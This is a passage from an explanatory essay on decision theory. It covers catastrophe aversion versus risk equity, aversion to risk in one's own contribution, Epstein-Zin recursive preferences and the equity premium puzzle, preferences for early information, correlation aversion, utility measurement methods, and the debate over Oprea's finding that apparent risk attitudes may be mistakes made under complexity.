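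This curve can't show how much lives are worth, because having one survivor rather than none matters most when described as the first life saved and least when described as avoiding the six-hundredth death. It can't show a stable attitude to risk in lives either, because the wording reverses that attitude. The two groups differed by 50 percentage points, so if they were otherwise alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently under the other wording. Some may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make their choices more reasonable but the experiment even weaker evidence of risk aversion. Others may well dislike risk in lives under either description, but we can't tell how many from these percentages.

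### Avoiding catastrophes and sharing risks fairly

Aversion to risk in lives can also conflict with fairness. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that an agent who judges policies by a utility function over the number of deaths can't both prefer to share risks equally and be averse to catastrophes.

The case of two people shows why. Suppose they have independent chances p and q of dying, and u(k) is the utility of k deaths. Multiplying out the probabilities of zero, one and two deaths gives

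EU = u(0) + (p + q)·[u(1) − u(0)] + pq·[u(2) − 2u(1) + u(0)].

If we make the two risks more equal without changing their sum, only the product pq changes, and it rises. The agent therefore prefers equal risks only if the last bracket is positive, which means that the second death lowers utility by less than the first. Such an agent is risk seeking in deaths. Someone averse to catastrophes has the opposite attitude and thinks two deaths together are more than twice as bad as one.

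Suppose a dangerous job carries a 20% risk of death for one worker, and two workers can divide it in several ways.

| Arrangement | Each worker's risk | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker does the whole job | 20% and 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Each does half, separately | 10% and 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| A coin toss decides who does the whole job | 10% and 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
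| They do it together and live or die together | 10% and 10% | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Every arrangement causes 0.2 deaths on average. Splitting the job equally between two workers is fairer than giving it all to one, but it is also a mean-preserving spread, because it moves 2 percentage points of probability from one death to none or two. Any strongly risk-averse agent that considers only the number of deaths therefore cannot prefer it. The rank-weighting agent considers giving the whole job to one worker as bad as 0.36 certain deaths, and splitting it as bad as about 0.364.

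The coin toss avoids the conflict by equalising the workers' risks without any chance that both die, which is possible because their risks are no longer independent. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) point out that Keeney assumed independence, which limits his result's relevance to real catastrophes, since an earthquake or a flood threatens many people at once. Bernard and his colleagues work out when a closer correlation between two people's risks makes the combined risk more catastrophic, as it does when the workers do the job together.

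Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguish the fairness of the process from the fairness of the eventual deaths. The coin toss is fair only in the first sense, because it gives both workers the same chance beforehand, but one may still die while the other lives. Only the last arrangement guarantees them the same fate, and it has by far the highest chance of killing both.

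Expected utility theory also can't easily explain why tossing a coin is better than assigning the job to one of the workers. If it is equally bad for either worker to do the job, the independence axiom implies that tossing a coin between them is just as bad. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. Stefánsson and Bradley count the objection in favour of their own theory, in which people can value a chance of something even if they don't get it.

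*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) tested how people resolve Keeney's conflict. It compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of N with an independent risk of 1/N for everyone. In a large population, the independent risks have about a 37% chance of killing nobody and a 26% chance of killing two or more. A majority showed catastrophe aversion rather than a preference for equal risks. However, later studies of attitudes to social risks have produced more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

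### Caution about the difference one makes

So far, the rescue service has considered only the people it could save itself. Suppose a coastguard is also at sea. The coastguard will save 300 people in good weather and none of them in bad weather, and the two are equally likely. The service can either save 100 other people in any weather, or stand by and save those 300 if the weather is bad.

| The service's choice | Total saved in good weather | Total saved in bad weather |
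|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 300 | 0 |
| Save the other 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Stand by as a backup | 300 | 300 |

The service's own contribution is, as before, either a sure 100 lives or an even chance of 0 or 300. If the rank-weighting agent applies its risk function to this contribution, it values standing by at only 75 lives, so it saves the other 100. If it applies the same function to the total, it stands by, because it values standing by at 300 lives and saving the other 100 at 100 + ¼ × 300 = 175. Saving the other 100 makes the service's own contribution certain but leaves the total at either 100 or 400, while standing by guarantees a total of 300.

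In *On the desire to make a difference* (2022), Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues argue that many would-be altruists are averse to risk in the difference they make. In their example, a donor chooses between two charities, each with a 50% chance of doing no good. Splitting the money might reduce the chance of achieving nothing to 25%, although giving it all to the slightly better charity does more good on average. Aversion to risk in the total amount of good in the world gives the donor no similar reason to split the money.

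The same point applies to the original choice between saving 100 people and gambling on 300. Suppose the number of people who survive other accidents that year is independent of this rescue and equally likely to be anything within a range of 100,000. If the rank-weighting agent cares about the total number of survivors, its risk premium for the gamble falls from 75 lives to about 0.2, and it takes the gamble. It prefers the sure 100 only if it considers this rescue in isolation, as people seem to do when they turn down small bets.

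To show that this kind of caution conflicts with benevolence, Greaves and colleagues describe a choice whose results depend on a coin toss. If the agent does nothing, the world will contain 10 units of good after heads and none after tails. Option A adds 10 units either way, for totals of 20 and 10. Option B adds nothing after heads and 20 + x after tails, for totals of 10 and 20 + x. Each option gives the world an even chance of 10 units or a larger total, which is 20 under A and 20 + x under B. For any positive x, B therefore gives the world better prospects by any standard that prefers more good to less. Yet an agent that applies either the square root or the rank-weighting formula to its own contribution chooses A whenever x is less than 20.

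Such agents can also defeat their shared aims. In another example, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing 0.9 lives, or a risky project, which saves either four lives or none. If both choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed. Each is a rank-weighting altruist who values the safe project at 1.1 lives and the risky one at 1, so both choose the safe project and together save the equivalent of 2.2 lives. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives for certain.

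Greaves and colleagues accept that purely benevolent people can also fail to reach the best joint result, for example because they are wrong about what the others will do. But Rio and Renzo make no such mistake. They could avoid the problem by being cautious about the difference they make jointly, but then it is unclear why they should leave out everyone else's contribution.

The argument doesn't count against being averse to risk in the total, and that aversion might even strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes. The argument also leaves open whether wanting to be sure of making a difference is wrong. Greaves and colleagues suggest that people may want this because it would make their own lives more meaningful, which is a different aim from making the world better.

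## Is aversion to risk the same as wanting steady consumption over time?

Most of the lotteries so far have paid out once, but people spend their money over many years and may care how evenly they spend it. The square-root agent finds an even chance of $0 or $100 as good as a sure $25. Suppose it applies the same function to each year's consumption and adds up the results. Then, with no chance involved, it finds $0 this year and $100 next year as good as $25 in both years, because √0 + √100 = √25 + √25.

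The standard economic model of choice over time has this structure. An agent maximises the expected value of

u(c₁) + β·u(c₂) + β²·u(c₃) + …,

where c₁, c₂ and so on are consumption in each year, and the discount factor β, usually a little below 1, makes later years count for less. Probabilities and discount factors both act as weights on u. The curvature of u therefore determines how much the agent dislikes risk and also how much it dislikes ups and downs over time.

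A person might dislike risk but not uneven consumption over time, or the reverse. A ski instructor may be happy to live well every winter and frugally every summer, yet refuse to stake a season's wages on a coin toss. The rank-weighting agent is an extreme case. It values every dollar equally, so it finds $0 this year and $100 next year as good as $50 in both, but it values a coin toss between $0 and $100 at only $25.

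### The elasticity of intertemporal substitution

Economists measure willingness to move consumption between years with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS). This is the percentage by which the ratio of later to earlier consumption rises when each dollar saved buys 1% more later. A person with a low EIS wants steady consumption almost regardless of the interest rate.

Take an agent with constant relative risk aversion γ, so that u′(c) = c^(−γ), and suppose each dollar it saves this year becomes R dollars next year. It saves until one more dollar would cost as much utility now as it adds later:

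c₁^(−γ) = βR · c₂^(−γ), and therefore c₂/c₁ = (βR)^(1/γ).

If R rises by 1%, the ratio c₂/c₁ rises by about 1/γ per cent, so the EIS is 1/γ. It is 2 for the square-root agent, 1 for Bernoulli's logarithm and 0.1 for an agent with a relative risk aversion of 10. In the standard model, an agent who is very averse to risk must also be very averse to uneven consumption over time.

### The equity premium puzzle

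This restriction became a practical problem in 1985, when the economists Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott described the equity premium puzzle. American shares had earned about six percentage points a year more than safe bonds. Shares do badly in recessions, when people can least afford losses, so investors should demand some premium for holding them. But the standard model predicts a much smaller premium than six points.

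A simplified calculation shows the size of the gap. In *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) use an average growth rate for consumption per person of 1.8% a year, with a standard deviation of 2.9%. If growth is independent from year to year, an asset that pays out in proportion to total consumption should earn a premium of about γ times the variance of growth. With γ = 10, the highest value Mehra and Prescott would accept, the premium is only 0.84 percentage points. Estimates of γ from choices between money lotteries are usually between 1 and 4, according to Alaoui and Penta, which makes the predicted premium even smaller.

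Raising γ also makes the predicted safe interest rate too high. People who want steady consumption and expect to be richer in future would like to borrow now. They can't all borrow, so the interest rate has to rise until they no longer want to. With γ = 10, growth adds 10 × 1.8 = 18 percentage points to the safe rate, and saving as a precaution against risk takes off about 4. Even if nobody were impatient, the rate would be around 14% above inflation, far more than safe bonds have paid.

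The 18 points come entirely from the dislike of uneven consumption. If we could keep risk aversion at 10 but set the EIS at 1.5, growth would add only 1.2 points. This would solve the interest rate problem, but the premium on shares would still be too small unless consumption is riskier than the simple calculation assumes.

### Recursive preferences

The theory that made this possible grew out of work on whether people care when they learn the outcome of a risk. In *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, Kreps and Porteus (1978) gave axioms for agents who care about this timing. No single utility function over lists of payoffs can represent such an agent's choices. The agent instead works backwards. It values each position it might be in next year, finds the certainty equivalent of the lottery over those positions, and combines this with what it consumes now. Economists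 call such preferences recursive.

In 1989, Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin used this structure to separate the two attitudes. In their best-known formula, the value of an agent's present position is

V = [(1−β)c^ρ + β·(E[V′^α])^(ρ/α)]^(1/ρ),

where c is consumption now and V′ is the still uncertain value of next year's position. All values are in units of consumption, so an agent that will consume 4 every year has V = 4. The three parameters have different roles:

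- α sets the attitude to risk. The certainty equivalent of next year's value is (E[V′^α])^(1/α), and relative risk aversion is 1 − α. (This α is an exponent, unlike Alaoui and Penta's coefficient of the same name.)
- ρ sets the attitude to uneven consumption. The EIS is 1/(1 − ρ).
- β sets the weight on the future.

Lowering α makes the agent more averse to risk without changing how it ranks streams of consumption that are certain. If α = ρ, the formula reduces to

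V^ρ = (1−β)c^ρ + β·E[V′^ρ],

and substituting the same expression for next year's value, and so on, gives the standard model again, with an expected discounted sum of c^ρ.

The parameters also affect different decisions. *Risk Aversion and Intertemporal Substitution in the Capital Asset Pricing Model* shows that an agent ignores the future when deciding how much to save if its EIS is 1, and when deciding how to divide its savings between assets if its relative risk aversion is 1.

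### Two coins

Suppose an agent lives for two equally weighted periods and has an EIS of 1. In this limiting case, where ρ approaches zero, the agent values a riskless consumption stream at its geometric mean, √(c₁c₂). A single coin toss before the first period determines consumption in both periods.

| | Heads | Tails | Value with a sum of logarithms | Value with α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coin | 4, then 4 | 1, then 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
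| Second coin | 4, then 1 | 1, then 4 | 2 | 2 |

Both coins give an even chance of 4 or 1 in each period. An agent that maximises the expected sum of logarithms values each period separately, so it finds the two coins equally good.

With α = −1, the agent first values each stream as a whole. The first coin leads to a stream worth 4 or one worth 1, and its certainty equivalent is

1/(½ × ¼ + ½ × 1) = 1.6.

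The second coin leads to a stream worth √4 = 2 whichever way it lands, so the agent faces no risk about the value of its whole life. Both agents would trade consumption between the periods on the same terms if nothing were uncertain, and they differ only in their attitude to risk.

### Paying for useless information

As a side effect, the separation can make the value of a consumption stream depend on when uncertainty is resolved. Suppose the agent with α = −1 will consume 4 in the first period, and a coin toss decides whether it consumes 4 or 1 in the second. If the toss comes before the first period, the whole stream is worth either 4 or 2, and the certainty equivalent is about 2.67. If the toss comes after the first period, the agent values the second period at 1.6 and the whole stream at √(4 × 1.6), or about 2.53.

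The agent would therefore give up about 5% of its consumption in both periods to have the coin tossed early. Consumption is already fixed, so the agent can't use the early news to plan. It prefers the early toss because it then applies its risk aversion to whole streams, where the better result is worth twice the worse one. With the late toss, it applies the same aversion to the second period alone, where the better result is four times the worse one.

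In Epstein and Zin's formula, an agent prefers early news if its relative risk aversion is above 1/EIS (the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution) and late news if it is below. The agent is indifferent only when the two are equal, as in the standard model. Using this formula to separate risk aversion from the desire for steady consumption therefore also gives the agent a preference about when news arrives.

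Epstein and colleagues asked how strong this taste is in the models economists use to explain share prices. In the most influential of these, published in 2004, Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron assumed that the growth rate of consumption undergoes small but long-lasting changes. Their model accounts for the equity premium with a relative risk aversion of 10 and an EIS of 1.5. The table gives the largest share of consumption, now and in every later period, that an agent would give up to learn in the next period what all its future consumption will be.

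| How consumption varies | Risk aversion | EIS | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting changes in growth and volatility | 10 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Long-lasting changes in growth and volatility | 7.5 | 1.5 | 24% |
| Independent growth each month | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5% |
| Independent growth each month | 5 | 0.2 | 0% |
| Rare disasters, constant probability | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters, changing probability | 3 | 1 | 42% |

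Epstein and colleagues find it hard to believe that anyone would give up a quarter or more of their consumption for news they can't use, though they admit this judgement is subjective. They argue that relief from anxiety can't explain the sacrifice, because a person who is anxious about waiting would change their attitude to a risk as its date approached, and recursive preferences rule that out. Kreps and Porteus suggested that early news might help with planning in ways the model leaves out, but Epstein and colleagues want a more concrete explanation before accepting that this could be worth so much. Setting the EIS close to 1 divided by risk aversion would remove most of the sacrifice but bring back the problem with interest rates.

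### Can one avoid the side effect?

Alaoui and Penta extend their own separation to consumption over time by applying g, their function for the attitude to risk, to the value of the whole stream. The agent then maximises the expected value of

g(v(c₁) + β·v(c₂) + β²·v(c₃) + …).

The curve v alone determines saving when nothing is uncertain, so here too investors can demand a larger premium on shares without wanting steadier consumption. If v is the logarithm, β is 1 and the coefficient of pure risk aversion is ½, the agent also values the two coins at 1.6 and 2. But it doesn't care when a toss happens, because only the probabilities of whole consumption streams matter to it.

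The function g also helps explain choices about prizes that arrive at an uncertain date. Suppose β = 0.9 and a prize adds one unit of value when it arrives. In the standard model, receiving it in exactly ten years is worth 0.35 units now, while an even chance of receiving it in one year or in nineteen is worth 0.52. The model therefore predicts that the agent prefers the uncertain date, although the average wait is the same. Alaoui and Penta note that this prediction conflicts with much experimental evidence. A sufficiently concave g reverses the preference.

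Discounting causes a problem for their agent, however. If the agent restarts the sum each year, a gamble that it used to discount now counts in full, so it becomes more cautious about the gamble as the date approaches and may abandon its plan. If it keeps the sum it started with, it sticks to its plans but becomes less cautious over the years only because time has passed.

According to Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019), in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, no existing model combines the three properties in their title. Time consistency means that an agent carries out its earlier plans, and temporal resolution indifference means that it doesn't care when it learns the outcome of a risk. But they find conditions under which all three properties hold in saving and investment problems. Outside such cases, it may be reasonable to accept a preference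 for early news in order to separate attitudes to time and risk, but that preference is much stronger in some models than in others.

### Experiments on early news

Experiments with money can't easily test whether people prefer to learn outcomes early for its own sake, because participants might use early news about their earnings to plan. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, therefore used time spent watching YouTube instead of money. Their 61 participants attended an introductory session and then two 90-minute sessions. When participants weren't watching videos, they had to move sliders on a screen, a task chosen to be dull.

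Meissner and Pfeiffer measured how much participants valued learning the result of a coin toss early. The toss decided whether a participant would watch videos for 5 or 85 minutes of the last session. Participants could have the toss at the end of the introductory session or five weeks later, just before the last one. Each option came with some YouTube time in the middle session, and the researchers varied the amounts. On average, participants gave up 4.52% of their viewing time to learn the result early. Most were indifferent, a minority strongly preferred the early toss, and nobody strongly preferred the late one.

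This doesn't refute the much larger figures in the table, which concern a lifetime's consumption rather than an afternoon of videos. A second result is more damaging to the formula. Meissner and Pfeiffer also estimated each participant's α, ρ and β from other choices and calculated how much the participant should have given up for early news. These predictions had no significant correlation with what participants gave up. The published version (2022) reports a negative correlation. People may well have separate attitudes to risk and to uneven consumption, but the difference between the two doesn't seem to produce their taste for early news, although the formula requires it to.

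How people prefer to learn about a risk also seems to depend on what is uncertain. In *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* (2024), most participants chose to learn an uncertain amount gradually but an uncertain probability all at once. Under Kreps and Porteus's theory, people have no reason to treat the two differently.

### Correlation aversion

The agent with α = −1 prefers the second coin because it pairs a bad period with a good one. This resembles the preference for hedged gambles over money and the yardstick, except that the two goods are now consumption in each of the two periods. Stanca (2023) studies a related attitude, aversion to risks that persist over time, in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*.

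Stanca compares a single coin toss that sets consumption in every period with a separate toss for each period. The single toss exposes the agent to a run of bad periods, but it also reveals the future at once, so an agent that likes early news has a reason to prefer each option. He calls an agent correlation averse if its dislike of persistence outweighs its liking for early news. The table shows the values for the agent with α = −1, again with an even chance of 4 or 1 in each period.

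| Arrangement | Value |
|---|---|
| One coin for both periods, tossed at the start | 1.60 |
| A coin for each period, tossed when the period begins | 1.69 |
| A coin for each period, both tossed at the start | 1.78 |

The separate coins are worth 1.69 to the agent, or 1.78 with early news, while a single coin is worth 1.60. So the agent prefers the separate coins even when it has to wait for the second toss. Stanca proves that this holds for a wide class of recursive preferences. If an agent likes early news at every discount factor, it is correlation averse exactly when it is averse to risk in value and its relative risk aversion in value never falls as value rises. Epstein and Zin's formula meets this condition whenever the agent is more averse to risk than it would be in the standard model.

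The result suggests a different explanation of the equity premium. Epstein and colleagues suggest that these models generate a large premium because agents penalise risks that resolve late. Stanca argues instead that the premium is high because agents dislike persistent risks, and that their preference for early news lowers it, since shares carry news about long-run growth.

But Stanca finds the implied dislike of persistence too strong. In a version of Bansal and Yaron's model with an EIS of 1, an agent with a relative risk aversion of 10 would give up about 40% of its consumption to remove all persistence from growth, and one with 7.5 would give up about 30%. A 2024 experiment by Kirsten Rohde and Xiao Yu found far weaker correlation aversion, which Stanca can match with a relative risk aversion between 1 and 1.2. Rohde and Yu also found that correlation aversion didn't depend on a taste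 for early news, whereas in Epstein and Zin's formula raising risk aversion strengthens both correlation aversion and the taste for early news. Stanca proposes a formula with an extra parameter that partly separates the two.

Correlation aversion can also affect policy. In Stanca's model, each period is a generation of a family, and children partly inherit their parents' ability. With logarithmic utility and no extra aversion to risk, the best rate of tax progressivity is 33% if luck in ability doesn't persist between generations, and 35% if it persists fairly strongly. With a relative risk aversion of 10, the rates are about 45% and 52%. Families that dislike persistent risk gain more from a tax that stops one generation's bad luck from passing to the next.

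### How does this differ from a risk function?

Rank-dependent theories and recursive preferences both address the complaint that one curve represents two attitudes, but they drop different axioms. An agent with Epstein and Zin's formula maximises expected utility when choosing between lotteries that all resolve at the same time, so it obeys the independence axiom in those choices and can't choose both A and D in Allais's problem. It violates the reduction axiom instead, because it cares when each stage of a lottery resolves.

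We also learn less about the reasons for caution from the formula than from a risk function. If an agent consumes only once, ρ drops out, and the agent's certainty equivalent for a lottery is (E[c^α])^(1/α). This could describe either Alice, who has little use for a second $50, or Bob, who dislikes the risk. If ρ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, we can attribute any further caution to a separate attitude to risk. But people may want steady consumption for other reasons, such as habit, in which case ρ doesn't measure what a second $50 is worth on a single occasion.

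The two separations can be combined. Epstein and Zin also described recursive preferences that replace expected utility with a rule allowing Allais's choices. If the agent in the two-coin example weights the values of whole streams as the rank-weighting agent would, the first coin is worth 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.75 and the second is still worth 2. Such combinations can strengthen the preference for early news. Epstein and colleagues tried a rule that gives extra weight to disappointing results, and set it to produce the same caution about a single month's growth as Epstein and Zin's formula. The agent would then pay roughly twice as much to learn its future early.

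## Can the two attitudes be measured apart, and are the patterns attitudes or mistakes?

To find out how much of someone's caution comes from each extra dollar mattering less to them, we have to measure riskless value without using lotteries. The simplest method is to ask them to compare gains. If a person says that going from $5,000 to $8,000 matters as much to them as going from $8,000 to $11,500, then $8,000 is halfway in value between the other two amounts. Most economists have distrusted such judgments since the early twentieth century because they rest on introspection rather than observed choices.

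Trade-offs over time provide a measure based on choices. Someone might find $2,000 now and $5,000 next year as good as $1,000 now and $8,000 next year, and also find $2,000 now and $8,000 next year as good as $1,000 now and $11,500 next year. Raising next year's money from $5,000 to $8,000 and raising it from $8,000 to $11,500 each make up for losing the same $1,000 today, so the two increases have equal value. The discount factor applies equally to both and cancels. This works only if the person values each year separately, and people don't always spend money in the year they receive it. A third method is to trade money against a second good, as Alaoui and Penta do with their yardstick.

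### Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method

Measuring the curvature of u is harder if people weight probabilities. The usual method is to ask for certainty equivalents and attribute the whole risk premium to u. For the rank-weighting agent, which values a chance p of x dollars at p²x, this method would produce a square-root utility curve, even though the agent's utility is linear.

Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe solved this problem in 1996 with the trade-off method. The person first considers a lottery that pays $5,000 with probability ⅓ and otherwise $2,000. The experimenter lowers the smaller prize to $1,000 and finds the larger prize, t₁, that makes up for this. If w is the weight the person gives to the larger prize, then

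w·u(t₁) + (1 − w)·u(1,000) = w·u(5,000) + (1 − w)·u(2,000),

and therefore

u(t₁) − u(5,000) = [(1 − w)/w]·[u(2,000) − u(1,000)].

The experimenter then repeats the question with t₁ in place of $5,000 and finds the amount t₂ that again makes up for lowering the smaller prize from $2,000 to $1,000. The right-hand side of the equation is the same as before, so the step from t₁ to t₂ adds as much utility as the step from $5,000 to t₁. This is true whatever w is, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how the person weights probabilities.

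| Agent | Start | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root agent with no other wealth | $5,000 | $9,391 | $15,155 | $22,291 |
| Rank-weighting agent | $5,000 | $13,000 | $21,000 | $29,000 |

The rank-weighting agent's steps are all $8,000, which shows that its utility is linear. They are large because it gives a one-third chance a weight of only 1/9. The square-root agent's steps keep growing. One weakness of the method is that each answer becomes part of the next question, so an early error affects all the later amounts.

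### Do the curves agree?

*Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) compared this measure with ratings from the same people. In the study, 47 students in France made trade-offs between imaginary lotteries in francs, each worth about a sixth of a dollar. The students also rated sure amounts, starting from the first trade-off step and naming the amounts that made every further step feel as large as the first. The table gives the average amounts in francs, starting from 5,000.

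| Step | From trade-offs between lotteries | From ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

Both curves are concave, and the differences between them are not statistically significant.

For 34 of the students, Abdellaoui and colleagues also measured certainty equivalents. One lottery gave a two-thirds chance of the student's top trade-off amount and otherwise 5,000 francs. An expected utility maximiser should find this as good as the fourth step, about 18,000 francs on average, because that is two thirds of the way up the utility scale. The students' average answer was about 13,300 francs. Under expected utility theory, this question gives a much more sharply curved u than the trade-offs do. But earlier studies had found that people give a two-thirds chance a weight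 of about 0.51, and with that weight the curves agreed again. Certainty equivalents for lotteries with a one-third chance of the better prize needed no correction, since people give that chance a weight close to one third.

In Dyer and Sarin's terms, this result means that g is a straight line. The utility function then measures riskless value, as Bernoulli thought, and the rest of the students' caution belongs in the risk function. But the two methods may agree less closely than the tests indicate. The ratings gave higher amounts at every step after the first, 12% higher by the last, and a sample of 47 may be too small to show that such a gap is real. The comparison also holds only for group averages. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that people answer the trade-off questions by judging strength of preference, which would help explain why the two methods agree.

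Comparisons with choices over time, by contrast, have found different utility curves. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt, l'Haridon and Paraschiv (2013), in *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?*, measured the same people's utility under risk and over time. In two experiments, the two curves were uncorrelated, and utility was more curved under risk.

In *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (2012), James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger asked students to divide money between an earlier and a later date. Sometimes both payments were certain, and sometimes each had a 50% chance of arriving. In the standard model, halving both probabilities halves both sides of the trade-off, so the division should stay the same. Instead, the students divided the money more evenly when it was uncertain. Andreoni and Sprenger concluded that people value certain and uncertain money differently. The students may instead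 have been hedging, since a separate draw decided each payment. Someone who puts everything on one date has a 50% chance of getting nothing, compared with 25% if they use both dates. An agent with a concave g would want this hedge even without a second utility function for uncertain money.

Evidence of this kind led Schmidt and Zank (2013), in *Chance Theory*, to propose a theory with two utility functions, one for the worst outcome of a lottery and another for possible improvements on it:

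value = v(worst outcome) + p₁h(improvement 1) + p₂h(improvement 2) + …

The curve v describes the value of sure wealth, and h describes the agent's attitude to chances of getting more. With v(x) = x and h(z) = z/2, the toss for $0 or $100 is worth $25, as it is to the rank-weighting agent. But a 90% chance of $100 is worth only $45, because every dollar the agent can't be sure of counts half. Whether "riskless" and "risky" utility agree seems to depend on how we measure riskless utility. Ratings support one curve, while choices over time suggest two, but those choices may also reflect a desire for steady consumption or for hedging.

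### Finding α

Alaoui and Penta suggest several ways to measure α, their coefficient of pure risk aversion. For a profit-maximising firm, riskless value is just money, so any risk aversion in its choices measures α directly. For a person, we need a real good that behaves roughly like the yardstick. We can infer f from how the person trades this good for money, and then infer α from the certainty equivalent of a money lottery.

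Economists could also assume a formula for f and estimate both attitudes from money lotteries alone, but the result would depend on the formula they chose. For example, Abdellaoui and colleagues fitted their data with a formula that amounts to an exponential function of a power of money. Alaoui and Penta could read the power as riskless value and the exponential as an attitude to risk, but the same formula fitted the students' ratings, which involved no risk.

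Measuring people's choices in several areas of life could help separate the two attitudes, because α should be the same in every area. Alaoui and Penta connect this approach with psychologists' questionnaires about many kinds of risky behaviour.

All of these methods assume expected utility theory, so probability weighting would produce a positive α estimate. The rank-weighting agent has f(m) = m and values a coin toss for $100 at $25, which would give an estimated α of about 0.024. A toss for $1,000 would give about 0.0024. Estimates that fall like this as the stakes rise would suggest that something other than α is affecting the valuations.

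### The same patterns without risk

All these measurements assume that people's choices express what they want. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by asking people to value payments that looked like lotteries but involved no risk. In one task, 90 of 100 boxes contained $25 and the other ten were empty. The lottery paid the contents of one box opened at random, while what Oprea calls its deterministic mirror paid the average of all the boxes, which was $22.50 for certain. Anyone who values a mirror at more or less than its average is making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

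In the main experiment, 184 online participants each valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors. With lotteries, they overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, and did the reverse with losses. This pattern was 97% as strong with mirrors. Participants also demanded well over $10 in half of the boxes to make up for losing $10 in the other half, even though the mirror paid a sure profit at any amount above $10. This apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

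People who showed these patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake people make when something is hard to value.

### Did the participants understand the task?

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (2025), Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu attribute the result to confusion among participants. Three quarters of them made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors at their average but still showed the usual patterns with lotteries.

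Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. He also shows that careless answers can look like probability weighting. Suppose 70% of people value every lottery at its expected value and the other 30% pick a number between $0 and $25 at random. The average value of a 10% chance of $25 is then $5.50 instead of $2.50, and that of a 90% chance is $19.50 instead of $22.50, even though nobody in the group has any attitude to risk. Careless people would also give similar answers for lotteries and mirrors, which could produce the correlation.

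In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, Oprea (2025) answers that the comprehension questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that most errors came early. Even among participants who made no errors, average valuations of mirrors differed significantly from the correct amounts in every task, and about three quarters of the deviations went in the usual direction. He thinks the median doesn't show these deviations because so many participants in this group gave exactly the right answer. The correlation between valuations of lotteries and mirrors also remained in this group.

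This shows that confusion about the rules, at least as the questions measured it, isn't the full explanation. It doesn't answer the point about careless responses, which move averages more than medians. Careless responses would also mostly err in the usual direction, since nearly all the available answers for a 10% chance of $25 are too high. Oprea might reply that carelessness is one response to complexity. In that case, both sides agree that some apparent attitudes to risk are mistakes, but disagree about how common they were in earlier experiments.

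Random answers can't cause the same bias in simple choices between two options, but the evidence from such choices is mixed. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made almost the same choices with lotteries as with mirrors, while Simonsohn cites one by George Wu that found large differences.

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran a larger series of experiments with more than 4,000 participants. People chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's expected value in half of the choices and $1 below it in the other half, so a risk-neutral person should take the sure amount half of the time, as should someone who answers at random. To test for the common-ratio pattern, the researchers also offered the same choices with every probability divided by five. In the riskless versions, each option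 paid a fixed amount that participants had to calculate.

The table's last two columns show, in percentage points, how much less often people took the safer option when the probabilities were cut. In the riskless columns, "sure" and "safer" refer to the matching options.

| Participants | Sure amount, with risk | Sure amount, riskless version | Drop, with risk | Drop, riskless version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
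| First experiment, usual procedure | 76% | 64% | 17 | 14 |
| First experiment, after writing down what each option pays | 74% | 55% | 15 | 6 |
| Oprea's kind of display, some comprehension errors | 75% | 58% | 10 | 4 |
| Oprea's kind of display, no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% | 16 | 0 |

Under the usual procedure, the riskless choices resembled the risky ones, as Oprea had found. People who understood the task were still cautious about real risks, but their riskless choices no longer resembled their risky ones. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the riskless patterns arose mainly because participants mistook those tasks for risky ones.

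This is good evidence that caution isn't just a failure to understand the options. But a risky choice has no correct answer to check it against, and people may use different methods for the two kinds of task, such as calculating when they know the payment is fixed and relying on intuition when it isn't.

### Noisy perception of numbers

People could look risk averse simply because they perceive amounts of money imprecisely. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) model a person who wants as much money as possible on average but perceives the logarithm of each amount with some random error. Because this perception is unreliable, the person's best estimate of an amount lies between what they perceive and the amounts they usually encounter.

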